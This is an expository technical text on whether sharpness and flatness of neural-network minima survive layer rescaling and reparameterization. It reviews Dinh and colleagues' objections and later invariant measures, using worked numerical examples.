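Dinh and colleagues begin with the Lebesgue volume of the low-loss region around a minimum. They prove that it is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is entirely zero. The proof puts a small box around the minimum, inside the low-loss region and away from the points where θ₁ is zero. T_α moves every point of the box without changing its loss, so the moved box also lies in the low-loss region, and the intermediate values of α connect it to the original. If the layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, the transformation stretches n₁ directions by α and shrinks n₂ directions by α. The volume of the box is therefore multiplied by the Jacobian determinant,

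α^(n₁−n₂)

When n₁ and n₂ differ, the volume of the moved box grows without limit as α goes to infinity or to zero. When they are equal, every moved box has the same volume as the original, but a large enough α moves the box entirely outside its old position. Repeating the move gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume, all in one connected region. Either way, the region has infinite volume, so all minima are equally flat by this measure and it cannot rank them. The proof does not apply to volume under a Gaussian initialization distribution, which can never exceed 1.

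The proof for the largest eigenvalue uses only one entry of the Hessian. If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, at least one diagonal entry γ is positive. Suppose it belongs to a first-layer weight. Rescaling changes this entry to γ/α². The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so a small enough α pushes it above any chosen number. The trace also exceeds that number, because at a minimum the trace is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue. So for any such minimum that generalizes well, there is another that computes the same function and is arbitrarily sharp.

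Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make many Hessian eigenvalues large, which answers the objection that a few steep directions do not matter if most directions are flat. Suppose the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights. Then for any number M, some rescaling makes at least r − m eigenvalues larger than M. The rescaling divides the weights of every other layer by β and multiplies the smallest layer by the factor that cancels these divisions. Along directions that do not change the smallest layer's weights, the curvature becomes β² times as large. Excluding the smallest layer removes at most m of the r curved directions, so at least r − m remain, and all of them become steep as β grows. A network with 600,000 nonzero eigenvalues and 5,000 weights in its smallest layer would have at least 595,000 steep directions. Biases reduce the number of eigenvalues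 that rescaling can control in deep networks.

Worst-case sharpness fails because rescaling can shrink the first layer's weights to length ρ, the search radius, which puts the point where the first layer is zero within reach. At that point the network gives the same output for every input, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as that of the best constant function. In the running example with ρ = 0.1, the point (0, 10) has a loss of ½ and is exactly 0.1 away from the minimum (0.1, 10). Within 0.1 of the minimum (1, 1), the loss rises by at most about 0.011.

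The one measure that Dinh and colleagues could not break in this way is random-subspace sharpness, a version of worst-case sharpness from Keskar and colleagues that searches only a randomly chosen subspace. The argument for the full space does not carry over because a random subspace almost never contains the step that sets a whole layer to zero. But the measure is still not invariant in the running example. If the subspace is the diagonal line, along which x and y change equally, the loss within a distance of 0.1 rises by at most 0.011 at (1, 1) and by as much as 0.26 at (10, 0.1). The problem is probably general, because for small steps the average rise along a random direction is proportional to the trace, which rescaling can make arbitrarily large.

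### The test on the running example

At the minimum (b, 1/b), the nonzero eigenvalue x² + y² equals b² + 1/b². Every row of the table describes the same function.

| Minimum | Nonzero eigenvalue | Worst-case sharpness at ρ = 0.1 (quadratic approximation) | Half-width across the valley at ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.071 |
| (3, 1/3) | 9.1 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

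Anyone who used these numbers to decide which function gradient descent prefers would be comparing a function with itself.

Rescaling can make the eigenvalue b² + 1/b² arbitrarily large, but never smaller than 2. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) argues similarly against Dinh and colleagues that scaling whole layers cannot change the ratio between the curvatures of two weights in the same layer, so a sharp minimum cannot always be made arbitrarily flat. For a network with two layers, write t₁ and t₂ for the parts of the trace that come from each layer. After rescaling, the trace is t₁/α² + α²t₂, which is never less than 2√(t₁t₂). A low trace is therefore informative, because the lowest value that rescaling can reach must be at least as low. A high trace may result only from one layer's weights being much larger than the other's.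 Some measures built to pass the rescaling test use the lowest reachable value.

### The effect on the computed volume

Rescaling also changes the local quadratic volume from the previous section. Because H becomes DHD, its determinant is multiplied by α^(2n₂−2n₁). The volume is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it is multiplied by α^(n₁−n₂), the same factor as for the small box. With 1,000 weights in the first layer, 100 in the second and α = 2, the factor is 2⁹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁷¹.

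Much smaller changes can reverse a comparison. Suppose network A has 10¹⁰⁰ times the local volume of network B, and both have layers of this size. Multiplying B's first layer by 1.3 and dividing its second by 1.3 leaves the function B computes unchanged but raises its local volume by a factor of about 10¹⁰², making it larger than A's.

Rescaling moves the weights in a direction that always has zero curvature, so this calculation needs a cut-off in that direction. The factor α^(n₁−n₂) is exact only if T_α moves the cut-off along with everything else. The running example has one weight in each layer, so the factor is 1. T₁₀ turns a small square around (1, 1) into a rectangle around (10, 0.1) that is ten times as long in x and a tenth as wide in y, so the area is the same. If the valley is instead cut to the same length along its floor at both minima, the piece at (10, 0.1) has about a seventh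 of the area of the piece at (1, 1). With a fixed Gaussian prior, the cut-off does not move, and the answer differs again because the prior gives less weight to (10, 0.1).

### Changing the coordinates

Dinh and colleagues have a second argument, which applies to any network and does not need ReLUs. The weights θ are only one way to label the functions that a network can compute. Let η be another set of labels, with θ = g(η) for some smooth one-to-one map g. At a minimum, the Hessian in the new coordinates is

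H_η = JᵀH_θJ

where J is the matrix of first derivatives of g. A map that stretches space around one minimum and leaves the rest alone can make that minimum as flat or as sharp as desired compared with the others. Dinh and colleagues construct such maps, which change distances only inside a ball around the chosen point.

Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish rescaling from reparameterization. Rescaling moves between two points in one weight space with one loss function, whereas reparameterization describes the same network in two weight spaces, so the loss function takes two forms. To show how reparameterization affects a volume calculation, they trained a network and estimated its log-evidence with the Laplace approximation. They then repeated the naive calculation after rewriting the network with weight normalization, which stores each weight vector as a length and a direction. The loss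 was identical, but the estimate fell from −212.7 to −227.1, with an uncertainty of about 3.5 on each. The Occam factor therefore changed by a factor of nearly 2 million.

Weight normalization also makes random-subspace sharpness uninformative. It parameterizes a weight vector as w = s·v/|v|, so multiplying v by a positive number leaves w unchanged but can give the curvature with respect to v any positive value. Dinh and colleagues conclude that every minimum is then equivalent to both an arbitrarily sharp minimum and an arbitrarily flat one.

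They trace the problem to the Bayesian argument for flat minima. That argument uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and stays the same when both are converted to new coordinates. Flatness replaces the divergence with a width measured in one particular set of coordinates, and that width can change when the coordinates do.

### The two valleys in new coordinates

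To see how reparameterization affects landing probability, we can replace the weight θ with η = θ² in the example of two valleys on a line. The interval from 0 to 10 becomes 0 to 100, the ridge moves from 3 to 9, and the valley floors run from 0.25 to 6.25 and from 36 to 49.

| | Uniform starts in θ | Uniform starts in η | η, with the old starts carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor widths, left to right | 2 : 1 | 6 : 13 | 6 : 13 |
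| Chance of starting on each floor | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.06 and 0.13 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Landing probabilities | 30 : 70 | 9 : 91 | 30 : 70 |

The left floor is twice as wide as the right one in θ but less than half as wide in η. If a program draws its starting value of η uniformly between 0 and 100, only 9 percent of runs land on the left. The density ratio is 1.5 to 7 in both coordinates because each floor happens to be in the middle of its basin, so the whole shift in landing probability comes from the volume term.

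If the program draws θ uniformly and then squares it, the starting distribution carries over to the new coordinate and the landing probabilities stay at 30 to 70. Downhill is the same direction in both coordinate systems, so every run still ends on the same floor. The change of coordinates alters the widths of the floors, and therefore their Lebesgue volume, but not the probability of starting on them, which is their volume under the initialization distribution.

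### Gradient descent takes a different path

With a single weight, transforming the starting distribution along with the coordinates is enough to keep the probability of reaching each solution the same. With two or more weights, that probability can still change, because the direction of steepest descent also depends on the coordinates.

A change of units in the running example shows this. Suppose we set x = 2u and run gradient descent on u and y instead of x and y. The gradient with respect to u is twice the gradient with respect to x, and each unit step in u moves x by two, so x moves four times as fast as before. The line that separates the two basins of attraction changes from x + y = 0 to x + 2y = 0. A run that starts at x = 3, y = −2 therefore ends on the positive branch in the original coordinates and on the negative branch in the new ones. If x and y start from a standard Gaussian,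 about 10 percent of starting points lead to a different branch after the change. Each branch still gets half of the runs by symmetry, but if the starting points were concentrated near (3, −2), nearly all runs would end on the positive branch in the original coordinates and on the negative branch in the new ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, give the general rule. If the original weights are w = G(v) and gradient descent with very small steps runs on v, then w changes at the rate

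dw/dt = −∂G ∂Gᵀ ∇L(w)

where ∂G is the matrix of first derivatives of G. Ordinary gradient descent on w would have the identity matrix in place of ∂G ∂Gᵀ. For wᵢ = vᵢ², one of their examples, the matrix is diagonal with entries 4wᵢ, so large weights move faster than small ones.

Reparameterizing the weights can change the function that training finds. Suppose a linear model has two positive weights and a single training example, with input (1, 2) and target 1, so every solution satisfies w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Both weights start at 0.01. Gradient descent on w ends at about w = (0.204, 0.398). If we instead write each weight as wᵢ = vᵢ² and run gradient descent on v from the same starting function, it ends at about w = (0.068, 0.466). Both solutions fit the training example perfectly, but on a new input (1, 0) they output 0.204 and 0.068.

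*Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (2020) notes that a reparameterization that preserves the metric, such as a rotation of the axes of weight space, leaves the path of continuous gradient descent unchanged. Kristiadi and colleagues add that, for sufficiently small steps, any change of coordinates makes no difference if the metric is converted together with the gradient. Standard training software converts the gradient by the chain rule but leaves the metric out, so running gradient descent in new coordinates amounts to using a different notion of length in the old ones.

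### Can a measure that ignores coordinates predict landing?

A measure that depends only on the functions and their losses, and takes no account of how training is set up, cannot predict where training ends in both θ and η. It gives the two valleys the same pair of numbers in both coordinates. But with uniform starts, 30 percent of runs land in the left valley in one coordinate and 9 percent in the other, so a single prediction cannot match both.

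This does not rule out every invariant measure. The volume of a floor under the initialization distribution is the same whether θ or η describes the weights, provided that the distribution is converted too. The volume does change, as it should, if the program draws its starting weights differently. Kristiadi and colleagues replace the Hessian H by G⁻¹H, where G is the metric, and show that its determinant, trace and eigenvalues stay the same in new coordinates as long as G is also converted. Such measures are invariant because they take the starting distribution or the metric as an input. Their values are the same for one training procedure written in two ways, but can differ between two procedures. A measure for predicting landing probability needs this kind of invariance.

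A flatness measure should be invariant under rescaling if it is meant to predict which function training reaches. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) uses the probability P(f) that randomly initialized weights compute the function f. Rescaling only moves weights within the set that computes f, so it leaves P(f) unchanged but can change local flatness arbitrarily. P(f) depends on the architecture and the initialization distribution as well as on f.

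Invariance under rescaling is a defect in a measure meant to predict which region of weight space training reaches. In the running example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps x² − y² constant, so the starting point determines where on the curve a run ends. With standard Gaussian starts, the chance that a run ends with |x| > 3 is about 0.2 percent, and the chance that it ends with |x| > 10 is about 10⁻²³. A measure with the same value at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) would not reflect this difference. Raw sharpness ranks the two points correctly in this case, but because the starting weights are rarely very unequal in size, not because flat places attract runs.

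The same distinction limits a defence of flatness in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017). The paper argues that rescaling the parameters requires rescaling the regularization coefficients, which express the prior, because otherwise the model changes. The two effects then cancel in the Bayesian evidence. This is a good answer when the rescaling is a change of coordinates, but for landing probability the initialization distribution is fixed and covers both minima. Under a standard Gaussian, the density at (10, 0.1) is about 5 × 10⁻²² times the density at (1, 1). Rescaling the prior to cancel this difference would describe a different training procedure from the one that was run.

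### The reply that practice fixes one parameterization

Someone who wants to predict which solution gradient descent will reach can reply that engineers train a given network in one parametrization, with one initialization distribution, and the prediction only has to hold there. Dinh and colleagues leave room for this reply because they conclude that flatness "can not be divorced from the particular parametrization", but don't claim that it is meaningless within one.

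There is evidence that rescaled versions of the same network behave differently when trained in ordinary coordinates. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the weights of image classifiers during training, which greatly changed the measured flatness, and found that it soon returned to a more typical value. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses an exactly solvable model whose global minima include arbitrarily sharp ones. SGD nevertheless selects solutions with one particular sharpness, which depends on the inputs, the target function, the depth and the label noise. So although every minimum has sharp copies, training does not necessarily reach them. The step size also limits which minima training can reach.

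Raw flatness can correlate with volume within one parameterization. Zhang and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on functions of seven binary inputs, where random sampling can measure P(f) directly, at least for the most probable functions. Flatness correlated well with P(f) among the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often. Nobody had rescaled these minima after training, and selecting the functions found most often favours those with large volumes. The result supports using flatness as a rough guide in that setting, but does not show that it would work for rare functions or much larger networks.

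One limit of this reply is that practitioners do not all use the same parameterization. Weight normalization and batch normalization (which standardizes the inputs of each unit over a batch of examples) are both in common use, and Dinh and colleagues treat both as reparameterizations. If one network is trained with normalization and another without it, a difference in their raw sharpness can reflect the different coordinates as well as any difference between the solutions.

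The right measure also depends on the optimizer, so two networks with the same weights and the same initialization distribution can need different measures if different optimizers trained them. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, uses a different metric from plain gradient descent. When they measured sharpness with each optimizer's own metric, Adam's minima were much sharper than SGD's.

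Fixing the coordinates also does not remove the rescaling symmetry. Two runs can reach the same function with weights that differ only by rescaling, and their raw sharpness will then differ. If the runs reach different functions, part of the difference in sharpness may still come from how the weights are balanced between layers. Anyone who compares raw sharpness has to show that the networks are similarly balanced, or remove the effect of balance from the measure.

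Researchers have mostly responded by changing the measure. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) still starts from the objection of Dinh and colleagues, and measures a change in the weights by how much it changes the network's predictions instead of by its ordinary length. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes a tension in the literature, where sharpness can be manipulated but invariant versions of it have again favoured flat minima. It proposes interpreting sharpness through the complexity of the learned function, because both sharp and flat models generalized perfectly on synthetic tasks.

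## Choosing a curvature measure that rescaling does not change

In the running example, adding 0.1 to the weight y raises it by 10% at the minimum (1, 1) but doubles it at (10, 0.1). Ordinary curvature treats both steps as equally long, so it gives different values at two points that compute the same function. The measures that pass the rescaling test define length with a different metric. A metric is a matrix G that may vary from point to point, and it gives a small step δ the squared length δᵀGδ. Euclidean length is the case where G is the identity matrix.

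### Combining the Hessian with a metric

Kristiadi and colleagues use the matrix G⁻¹H in place of H. A change of coordinates with derivative matrix J turns H into JᵀHJ at a minimum, as in the previous section. It also turns G into JᵀGJ, because a step must keep its length whatever labels it carries. Then

(JᵀGJ)⁻¹(JᵀHJ) = J⁻¹(G⁻¹H)J

The right-hand side has the same eigenvalues as G⁻¹H, and therefore the same trace and determinant. The determinant result also follows more directly, because the reparameterization multiplies both det H and det G by (det J)², which cancels in the ratio det H / det G.

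Their worked example rescales the weights of the loss Σθᵢ² to ψ = 3θ. The Hessian falls from 2 to 2/9 along every weight. With 1,000 weights, the determinant shrinks by a factor of about 10^954 and the ellipsoid formula gives a volume about 10^477 times as large, although only the units have changed. The metric G, which is the identity in the old coordinates, becomes 1/9 along every weight in the new ones, so G⁻¹H is still 2.

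The invariant determinant also yields a volume. Kristiadi and colleagues measure volume under a metric by multiplying ordinary volume by √det G. For the ellipsoid around a quadratic minimum with positive eigenvalues, this gives

V = π^(n/2)/Γ(n/2 + 1) × (2ε)^(n/2) / √det(G⁻¹H)

In the example of two valleys on a line, if length in θ is ordinary length, then the metric in η = θ² is 1/(4η). With this metric, the floors have lengths 2 and 1 in η, as they do in θ, whereas ordinary length in η would give 6 and 13. But most runs end on the right floor, which is the shorter one, so a volume that doesn't depend on the coordinates can still rank the valleys wrongly.

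The same repair works for the path of training. Continuous gradient descent with a metric follows

dθ/dt = −G⁻¹∇L(θ)

In the earlier example, replacing x with u = x/2 made a run starting at (3, −2) end on the other branch. The Euclidean metric on x becomes 4 in the coordinate u, so dividing the gradient by 4 cancels the extra speed, and the run returns to its original branch. Natural gradient descent, which uses the Fisher information matrix as its metric, has a reputation for being invariant to reparameterization, unlike ordinary gradient descent. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that this invariance is not special to the Fisher metric, and that with any metric it becomes less exact as the steps get larger.

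Two conditions limit these results. Away from a minimum, where training usually stops, the ordinary Hessian gains an extra term under a nonlinear change of coordinates, and cancelling it requires a correction for how the metric varies from point to point. People also sometimes call two setups reparameterizations of each other when they are not. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that the standard and neural tangent kernel parameterizations, which scale the weights differently according to layer width but draw them from the same Gaussian, are different models with different priors, so an invariant measure need not give them the same value.

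Kristiadi and colleagues leave rescaling to future work. The Euclidean metric is the identity both before and after a rescaling, so G⁻¹H is just H, which rescaling changes. To pass the test, a metric has to vary over weight space in the way the Hessian does, so that G becomes DGD when H becomes DHD. One metric that does so is

G = diag(1/x², 1/y²)

At any minimum of the running example, G⁻¹H then has rows (1, x²) and (y², 1). Its trace is 2 and its determinant is 1 − x²y² = 0, so its eigenvalues are 0 and 2 at every b.

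This metric measures relative changes, so doubling a weight covers the same distance whether the weight starts at 0.1 or 10. It becomes ordinary length in the coordinates ln x and ln y, where the positive branch of minima is a straight line and rescaling moves points along that line. For ε = 0.005, the low-loss strip is 0.14 wide everywhere but infinitely long, so its volume is still infinite and only the curvature across the valley is informative.

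The relative metric also differs from the metric of ordinary gradient descent. Continuous descent under the relative metric keeps x/y constant, whereas ordinary continuous descent keeps x² − y² constant. Starting from (2, 1), descent under the relative metric ends at (1.41, 0.71) and ordinary descent ends at (1.82, 0.55). If x and y start with opposite signs, as they do in half of all Gaussian starts, descent under the relative metric shrinks both weights towards zero and never fits the data. A metric that makes curvature invariant under rescaling can therefore correspond to a different optimizer from the one used in training.

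### Scaling the perturbation by the size of the weights

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes the search region of worst-case sharpness. It divides the step in each weight by the size of that weight before computing the length:

max L(w + δ) − L(w) over √(Σ(δᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ ρ

For small ρ, adaptive sharpness is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of WHW, where W is the diagonal matrix of weight sizes |wᵢ|. WHW has the same eigenvalues as W²H, which is G⁻¹H for the relative metric, so adaptive sharpness is the worst-case version of the measure above. In the running example, every entry of WHW is 1 on the positive branch, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at every b. Even without the quadratic approximation, adaptive sharpness is the same at every minimum on the curve. With ρ = 0.1, the loss rises by at most 0.0107 at each one.

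Measuring distance relative to each weight's size also counters Dinh and colleagues' argument against worst-case sharpness, which relied on shrinking a layer until zero came within the search radius. The relative distance from (0.1, 10) to (0, 10) is 1, and it stays 1 as x shrinks further. With ρ below 1, no step in the search region can bring any weight to zero.

Adaptive sharpness can change when the coordinates change, because the size of a weight depends on where zero lies. If a program stores a weight of 1 as 1 + u with u = 0, the search region allows no change in u, so that weight adds nothing to the measure. The same happens in the usual coordinates to a weight that is exactly zero. In a network where pruning has set nine tenths of the weights to zero, adaptive sharpness measures the loss only along the remaining tenth. Converting the metric along with the coordinates would fix the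 problem with u but not the problem with pruned weights.

Nor does adaptive sharpness give a volume. It depends on one eigenvalue, which can rank two regions in the wrong order.

### Relative flatness

Petzka and colleagues proposed relative flatness in 2021, for one layer at a time. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, give its formula as

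κ = Σᵢⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ Tr(Hᵢⱼ)

where wᵢ holds the weights going into unit i of the layer, ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is the inner product of two such vectors, and Hᵢⱼ holds the second derivatives that pair the weights of unit i with those of unit j. Multiplying the layer by α multiplies every inner product by α² and divides every second derivative by α², so κ stays the same. For the weight x in the running example, κ is x²·Hₓₓ = x²y² = 1. It is also 1 for y, and the two add up to 2, the trace of G⁻¹H under the relative metric.

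Taleghani and colleagues adapted the measure to convolutional networks, which slide small arrays of weights, called kernels, over an image. They treat networks whose last convolutional layer has one kernel per class, followed by an average over all image positions and a softmax, the function that turns the class scores into probabilities. For a single input, the trace of the Hessian for these kernels is exactly

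Tr H = Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) × |φ̄|²

where ŷⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and φ̄ is the average patch of features that the kernels receive. This formula needs no second derivatives and no random sampling. In a test with 10 kernels, a batch of 10 random inputs and every weight set to 1, it took 0.002 seconds. Hutchinson's method with 500 random vectors took 3.6 seconds and had an average error of about 0.6 percent. To get relative flatness, Taleghani and colleagues multiply the term for each class by the squared length of its kernel.

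They describe the resulting measure as invariant to neuron-wise reparameterization. It does stay the same when a whole layer is rescaled, but rescaling a single unit in the previous layer can change it. Suppose that a final layer receives two features of 0.5 each and that the weights on them are both 1. The measure is proportional to the squared length of the weights times the squared length of the features, which is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 does not change the function a ReLU network computes. However, the squared length of the weights becomes 1.01 and that of the features becomes 25.25, so the measure is 25.5 times as large. The running example does not show this because it has only one hidden unit.

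The convolutional version also drops the cross terms between different classes that Petzka's formula includes. Adding the same vector to every kernel changes all class scores by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. The cross terms make the sum over classes equal to the variance of the kernels under the predicted probabilities, which a common shift does not change. Without them, a large enough shift can make the measure arbitrarily large.

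The factor ŷ(1 − ŷ) causes a related difficulty because it shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If two classes have scores 5 apart, doubling the kernels moves the scores 10 apart. The squared kernel lengths go up by a factor of 4, but ŷ(1 − ŷ) falls from 0.0066 to 0.000045, so the measure drops to about 1/37 of its value. Every predicted label stays the same, so anyone who identifies a function by its labels, as Mingard and colleagues do, would assign two very different flatness values to one function.

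Relative flatness is a trace computed for one layer with all the others held fixed. It does not give the volume of the low-loss region, and can at most help to bound the size of a slice through it.

### Using the Fisher information matrix as the metric

A network that outputs probabilities suggests a metric of its own. The Fisher information matrix has the entries

Fᵢⱼ = E[∂log p/∂θᵢ × ∂log p/∂θⱼ]

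where p is the probability that the network assigns to an output and E is an average over inputs and outputs. A small step δ changes the predictions by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about ½δᵀFδ. Lengths under this metric therefore measure how far the predictions move. Since rescaling does not move the predictions at all, F becomes DFD under rescaling, as the test demands. It also changes correctly under a change of coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that standard software does this conversion automatically, through the chain rule.

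According to *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, Jang and colleagues proposed a Fisher-based sharpness measure in 2022 that is invariant under both changes for ReLU networks, and used it to regularize training. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* itself uses the trace of F⁻¹H and justifies this choice with Čencov's theorem. By that theorem, the Fisher metric is the only metric on a family of probability distributions that stays the same when the data are replaced by a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps all their information about the parameters. But the theorem concerns distributions, and many weight settings can give the same distribution. On weight space, the Fisher matrix assigns zero length to some steps, so it is not a proper metric and has no inverse.

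The running example already has this defect. If the output xy is the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, then F has rows (y², xy) and (xy, x²). At every minimum, F equals the Hessian and has one zero eigenvalue. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* assumes that the network is overparameterized and that F is positive definite around every minimum. But F is not positive definite for a ReLU network, whatever inputs it is averaged over, because rescaling a hidden unit never changes the output. Each active hidden unit therefore adds a direction of zero length under F. An overparameterized network has far more such directions when the average covers only the training inputs.

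A pseudoinverse, which inverts only the nonzero part of a matrix, avoids the division by zero. In the running example, it gives a trace of 1 at every b. At a perfect fit under squared error, H equals F if both use the same training inputs and the Gaussian has unit variance. The trace of the pseudoinverse times H is then the number of directions with nonzero curvature, regardless of how large the curvature is. A minimum with curvatures 100 and 50 therefore gets the same value, 2, as a minimum with curvatures 2 and 1, even though the second is much flatter.

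Practitioners usually damp F instead, by adding a small number λ to its diagonal. At a perfect fit, the trace of (F + λI)⁻¹H is then the soft rank of Shoham and colleagues, with λ in the role of the prior, so it still only counts directions.

The experiments in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* use a cheaper estimate that keeps only the diagonals of both matrices and adds damping to F. In the running example this is

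y²/(y² + λ) + x²/(x² + λ)

With λ = 0.01 it gives 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1). The damping term is a small Euclidean metric, so the result depends on rescaling again. The work acknowledges that its estimate is only approximately invariant, and suggests that exact invariance under arbitrary changes of coordinates would need a structured approximation such as K-FAC, which keeps blocks of the Fisher matrix. But Kristiadi and colleagues note that K-FAC is invariant only under a limited class of coordinate changes.

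*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* also claims that SGD's probability concentrates exponentially on minima where the trace of F⁻¹H is small. It derives this from a long-run distribution of the weights proportional to exp(−(B/η)L), where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. If that density is taken with respect to ordinary volume, the probability of a quadratic valley is proportional to 1/√det H, which rescaling can change. If it is taken with respect to volume under the metric, the probability is proportional to 1/√det(F⁻¹H), which is invariant. Neither probability depends on the trace alone. For example, if F⁻¹H has eigenvalues 1 and 1 at one minimum and 1.99 and 0.01 at another, the traces are equal, but the second valley would get about seven times the probability when volume is measured under the metric.

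### Treating rescaled copies as one point

One can also remove steps along the curve of minima, rather than correct their length, by working in a quotient space. This space has one point for each orbit, which is the set of all weight settings that rescaling can reach from a given one. For positive x and y in the running example, the product p = xy labels the orbits, so the whole positive branch of minima becomes the single point p = 1. As a function of p, the loss is ½(p − 1)², which has curvature 1.

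Dong and Cheng (2026) apply this to networks with one hidden layer in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*. They merge weight settings that differ only by rescaling or reordering hidden units. They distinguish false flatness, the zero curvature that any network has along its orbits, from intrinsic flatness, the low curvature that remains on the quotient. A step's squared length is the average squared change it causes in the network's outputs on the training inputs. In the running example, a step's length is its ordinary length in p, so the curvature is 1 at every b.

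The construction requires that only the orbit directions leave the training outputs unchanged. Dong and Cheng exclude points where a hidden unit has died or where two units compute the same feature. But the condition can fail everywhere if there are too few training examples. A network with m hidden units, d inputs and one output has m(d + 1) weights and m rescaling directions, so the condition needs at least md training examples. With 100 hidden units and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is 78,400 examples, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. The metric on the quotient therefore becomes singular again for overparameterized networks, where people most want a flatness measure.

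Even where it exists, this metric cannot rank perfect fits. When the loss is half the mean squared error, its second derivative along a step from a perfect fit is the average squared change in the outputs, which is also the step's squared length under the metric. Every eigenvalue of the effective Hessian there is therefore exactly 1. The Fisher measure gives the same result because it also measures length by changes in the output.

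Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian on the quotient, without fixing a metric there. He proves that, under squared error and a perfect fit, this trace equals the average squared length of the gradients of the outputs at the training examples. Those lengths depend on the metric, so the general theory does not determine how flat any particular network is. In small experiments, he chooses a metric and computes the measure for two-layer ReLU networks.

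Miyagawa connects the measure to the stability of SGD running on the quotient, close to a perfect fit. If the average squared distance from the solution never grows in one step, the flatness value is at most 2B/η, which is 640 for a batch size B of 32 and a learning rate η of 0.1. He tested 27 combinations of batch size and learning rate on a network with 10 hidden units and 25 training examples, and the limit held for all 11 that were stable. The bound rules out some solutions but does not measure how likely SGD is to reach the others.

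Ordinary SGD does not run on the quotient, however. In the running example, small steps change the product at the rate

dp/dt = −(p − 1)(x² + y²)

The weights (0.707, 0.707) and (5, 0.1) both give p = 0.5, but p changes 25 times as fast from the second. In *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Miyagawa, 2026), the reduction to a quotient requires both the average step and the noise to depend only on the quotient point, a condition ReLU networks do not automatically meet. With finite steps, the choice of weights also matters at the minima. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is below 20, so it can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), although the quotient curvature is 1 at both.

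Choosing which copies to merge is a bigger problem for transformers than for simple ReLU networks. An attention head, the part of a transformer that determines which words influence one another, scores pairs of words using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of that matrix leaves all scores unchanged. In a head with 64 internal dimensions, these changes span 4,096 directions in parameter space, only 64 of which rescale a single dimension.

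A measure that is invariant under rescaling can still change under this larger group. Take a linear network with two hidden units, incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weights (1, 0), trained on the single example from the running example. Rotating the hidden units by 45 degrees turns all four weights into 0.707 and leaves the function the same. The ordinary nonzero eigenvalue stays at 2, but the eigenvalue that determines adaptive sharpness falls from 2 to 1. The quotient approach, which researchers extended to transformer symmetries in 2025, requires specifying the whole group in advance. Using the Fisher matrix avoids this requirement, because a symmetry of the function leaves the predictions unchanged.

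### What justifies a metric or a group

A loss with two solutions allows the measures to be compared on functions that compete. Let

L = ⅛(xy − 1)²(xy − 3)²

The network multiplies its input by p = xy. The loss is zero at p = 1 and p = 3, and its curvature in p is 1 at both. If the weights x and y start from a standard Gaussian and gradient descent takes very small steps, runs that start with p below 2 end at p = 1, and the others end at p = 3.

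| | Unchanged by | Multiply by 1 | Multiply by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ordinary eigenvalue that rescaling can reach | Rescaling | 2 | 6 |
| Largest eigenvalue in adaptive sharpness | Rescaling | 2 | 18 |
| Relative flatness of x | Rescaling a whole layer | 1 | 9 |
| Fisher measure with pseudoinverse | Rescaling, new coordinates | 1 | 1 |
| Quotient curvature with the output metric | Rescaling, new coordinates | 1 | 1 |
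| Landing probability | | 97% | 3% |

Each of the five measures has the same value for every rescaled copy of a function, but they give different comparisons between the two functions. Multiplication by 3 is nine times as sharp under adaptive sharpness and relative flatness, three times as sharp under the lowest reachable eigenvalue, and equally sharp under the last two measures. Invariance is therefore not enough to choose among them. Kristiadi and colleagues argue similarly about coordinates that, since any metric gives invariance when it is converted properly, the invariance of the Fisher metric should not be the reason for choosing it.

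The choice of metric has to depend on what the measure is for. A metric that measures changes in the output is well suited to studying how sensitive the predictions are to small parameter changes. Studying the path of an optimizer requires the metric that the optimizer uses. For plain gradient descent this is the Euclidean metric, which gives curvature values that change under rescaling. A volume meant to represent the probability of starting in a region has to be computed from the initialization distribution.

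For a Gaussian initialization with variance 1/α, the natural metric is G = αI, which measures steps in standard deviations of the starting weights. The product of square roots in MacKay's Occam factor is then

∏ √(α/(λᵢ + α)) = 1/√det(I + G⁻¹H)

so it stays the same under a linear change of coordinates if the prior changes too. It does change under rescaling, as a volume under the initialization distribution should.

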